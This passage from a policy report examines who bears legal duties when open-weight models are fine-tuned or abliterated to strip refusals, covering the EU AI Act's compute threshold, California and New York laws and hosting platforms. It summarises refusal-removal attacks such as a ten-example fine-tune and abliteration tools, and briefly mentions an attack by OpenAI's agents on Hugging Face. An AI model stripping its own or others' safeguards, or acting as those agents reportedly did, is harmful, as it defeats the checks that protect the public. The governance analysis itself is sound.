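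The Act doesn't set out when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), modifiers become providers only if their change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

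The guidelines note that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so

share of original compute ≈ tokens in the fine-tuning run / tokens in the original training

The ten-example attack on Llama-2-7b-Chat processed 50 answers in five steps. At a generous 500 tokens each, that is 25,000 tokens, compared with 2 trillion in pretraining:

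25,000 / 2,000,000,000,000 = 1 / 80,000,000

The ten-example attack would have needed about 27 million times as much training to reach one-third of the original training. Assuming examples of the same length, one pass over Alpaca's 52,000 examples uses far more training than the attack, about one part in 77,000 of the original, but it weakened refusal less. Abliteration involves no training. By token count alone, someone could repeat all of Olmo 3's post-training more than forty times before crossing the threshold, so even replacing a model's entire safety training would fall below it.

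A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if that model has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. The ten-example attack took about 10¹⁵ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

The Commission set the bar so high because a modification of that size probably uses a lot of new data, which matters for the documentation and copyright duties, and may change the model in ways the original provider could not foresee. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the test today, calls it primarily forward-looking and says that the approach may change. A spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses do not develop general-purpose models of their own (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). A lower bar would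 burden many companies that adapt someone else's model for ordinary work. The threshold is a sensible way to decide who should write documentation, but it is a poor measure of whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

A stricter reading may be possible. Removing refusals from a model with systemic risk could be said to change that risk significantly, whatever the compute used, and the guidelines describe the one-third figure as only indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states more firmly that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

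Even a modifier who crosses the threshold has duties only for the change and the data used for it, unless the model is one with systemic risk. In that case, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

The guidelines leave open whether the customer or the company counts as the modifier in hosted fine-tuning, but they suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would point to the company. For open weights, the definition of placing a model on the market requires a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads an edited model for free might fall outside the rules altogether.

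Other scholars would sort modifications by kind. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg proposed in 2025 to treat minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and major fine-tuning, preference training and "jailbreaking and related interventions" as substantial. Under this proposal, someone who published an abliterated model could become its provider. Fine-tuning on ten examples would be hard to classify, because it looks minor in size but resembles jailbreaking in effect. A company that accidentally weakened refusals while training on customer-service data would probably stay in the insubstantial category.

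### What stays with the original developer

When a modifier doesn't become the provider, the original developer is still the provider of the original model. The Commission's reasoning implies that the developer then has some responsibility for what others do to the model. The Commission moves duties to large-scale modifiers because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the resulting change in systemic risk, but a developer can easily foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals.

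The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of models with systemic risk can sign as a way to comply with the Act, makes this more explicit. Signatories commit to safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release the model. A developer who publishes weights would struggle to meet that standard with refusal training alone, since every model in *TamperBench* was vulnerable to at least one attack. The Code's other examples of safety measures, such as filtering the training data and withholding the weights at first, are easier to justify.

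The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring tests that match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, with fine-tuning listed as one way to do this. Signatories must also give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. This lets outsiders measure what a copy without safety training could do. The Code suggests that developers monitor software repositories and public forums after release for patterns of use. It also lists withdrawal and recall among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

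The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Most of the small models in the fine-tuning experiments are outside the Code's scope.

Separate rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that a third party that substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider, and that the initial provider must, where relevant, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes. Retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the system's original assessment did not foresee or plan for it. The criteria are the effect and purpose of a change, not its compute. However, the related duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest, and a general chatbot running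 on someone's laptop is not usually a high-risk system. Ansari cites Kontosis's criticism that the Act's focus on models puts duties on developers but leaves responsibility for harms after deployment substantially unresolved.

### California and New York

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that addressed modified copies of models. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Any smaller fine-tune would have counted as a derivative of the original. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from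 cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The original developer therefore remained responsible under the bill when someone cheaply removed a model's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 doing this to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one fifty-thousandth of the bill's limit, although fine-tuning a model large enough for the bill to cover would have cost more. The bill's shutdown requirement was narrower and applied only to copies the developer controlled, so developers did not have to switch off weights on other people's machines.

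Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected that the bill would hold the original developer responsible for misuse that no developer could fully predict, and that it would harm open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 for a different reason, arguing that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

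Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying includes making a model available to others for modification, so publishing weights counts. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A start-up that downloads a frontier model and removes its refusals would not qualify. The law also does not expressly require the original developer to test a copy that others have altered.

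The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to describe how they tested whether someone could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained to imitate its outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, she and the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely.

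### Proposals in Congress since April 2026

In late April 2026, NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium, demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House of Representatives. According to WXXI News, Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee afterwards called the software's ready availability frightening. WXXI News did not report any proposed law.

The bill that followed in July responded to a different event, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models. Such an order works against a company that runs its own model. It could also stop a company from offering an altered open-weight model as a service, but no single operator could switch off the copies on private computers.

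Limiting the release of weights would act earlier. In July, Masnick (2026), writing in the opinion collection *ai safety*, described an open letter that Nvidia organised against a ban or limits on open-weight models. He said the Trump administration had considered such measures. OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days after it came out, but Anthropic did not. Masnick accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while supporting restrictions that would remove what makes open models useful. His article is a polemic, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing limits because it sells the chips that open models run on.

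### Licences and hosting platforms

A developer can also forbid changes by contract. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2, for example, bars users from intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. Han and Takahashi nevertheless found a Llama 3.2 derivative on Hugging Face that its uploader had labelled as abliterated, a label anyone could search for.

The EU's rules give developers some reason not to write licences that forbid removing refusals. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from several documentation duties, but only if the licence lets anyone modify the model freely. The guidelines allow proportionate safety terms that restrict use in dangerous applications, but they do not mention bans on removing refusals, and a developer who included one might lose the exemption.

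Model derivatives re-uploaded to hosting platforms also do not reliably keep the original's use restrictions, according to research cited in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Someone who downloads the third or fourth version may never see the developer's terms.

Under the EU guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to another company's repository is the provider, and the host is not. Hosts have their own rules, however. Hugging Face removed one version of GLM-5.3 while similar ones stayed up, which suggests that it enforces its content policy unevenly.

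### Where to put the duty

Tse and colleagues' framework is a voluntary set of recommendations from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the maker of GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues say developers of the most capable open-weight models need to fine-tune them as an attacker would and test the results for dangerous abilities before release. They argue that a developer should judge a model by the most that a well-resourced person could get it to do. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models.

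The results would determine how a developer releases the model. Full release is appropriate only if the risk remains broadly acceptable for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions as well as for the original. If the risk is tolerable only with further measures, the developer should release the model in stages or to approved users. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues would also set the limit lower for open weights than for an equally capable hosted model, because a skilled team can strip the safeguards once and republish the model for people who could not have removed them themselves.

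Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It gave vetted security partners access first, then widened access, and published the full weights in August, only after its safety evaluations. The staging gave defenders time, but by 31 August a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration was selling a version without many of the usual safeguards, as Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

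The main objection to putting the duty on developers, made by Li, is that they would answer for the acts of strangers. This objection is weaker against a duty to test than against liability for harm. A developer can know that someone will remove a model's refusals without predicting every misuse, and OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that a company can measure the result beforehand. But a developer can't test for all the knowledge that a modifier might add, and the cost would be hardest on small organisations if the duty covered models below the frontier. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier.

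A duty on modifiers would fall on the people who choose to remove the safeguards. Some of them are easy to find, such as Abliteration, which has a website, a product and paying customers. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the company offers an optional moderation layer but has not yet put robust identity checks in place. Its co-founder argues that defenders need uncensored models to imitate attackers. A regulator could require identity checks without settling that argument. Under the EU's one-third test, though, a company like this would probably not count as the provider of the model it sells, because removing refusals takes so little compute.

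The main objection to relying on this duty is that most modifiers are harder to reach. Anyone can edit a model at home in minutes and upload it under a false name, or never upload it. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times in different countries, which makes it difficult to decide who is accountable for a harm. People who weaken a model's refusals by accident may not know that they have anything to report.

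Hosting platforms are fewer and easier to identify, so Tse and colleagues see them as the natural place for checks on who downloads a model. Researchers have methods for tracing a copy to its original and for marking weights with marks that survive modification, but determined users can defeat both. The main objection is that hosts would have to judge thousands of models whose uses they can't see. The same stripped model may serve a security researcher and a criminal, and a cautious host might cut off both. Taking models down also moves them elsewhere. The developer of Heretic, the program that automates abliteration, told NPR that he is working to keep it available if platforms take abliterated models down.

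Tse and colleagues conclude that it is "not yet settled" who bears responsibility when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. They cite a more limited proposal from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, under which developers and open-source communities would agree on shared rules, state prohibited uses and tell users what risks and security duties come with a downloaded model. This could help an organisation that adopts a modified copy without knowing what its maker changed, but it would do nothing about a user who chose the copy because it no longer refuses.
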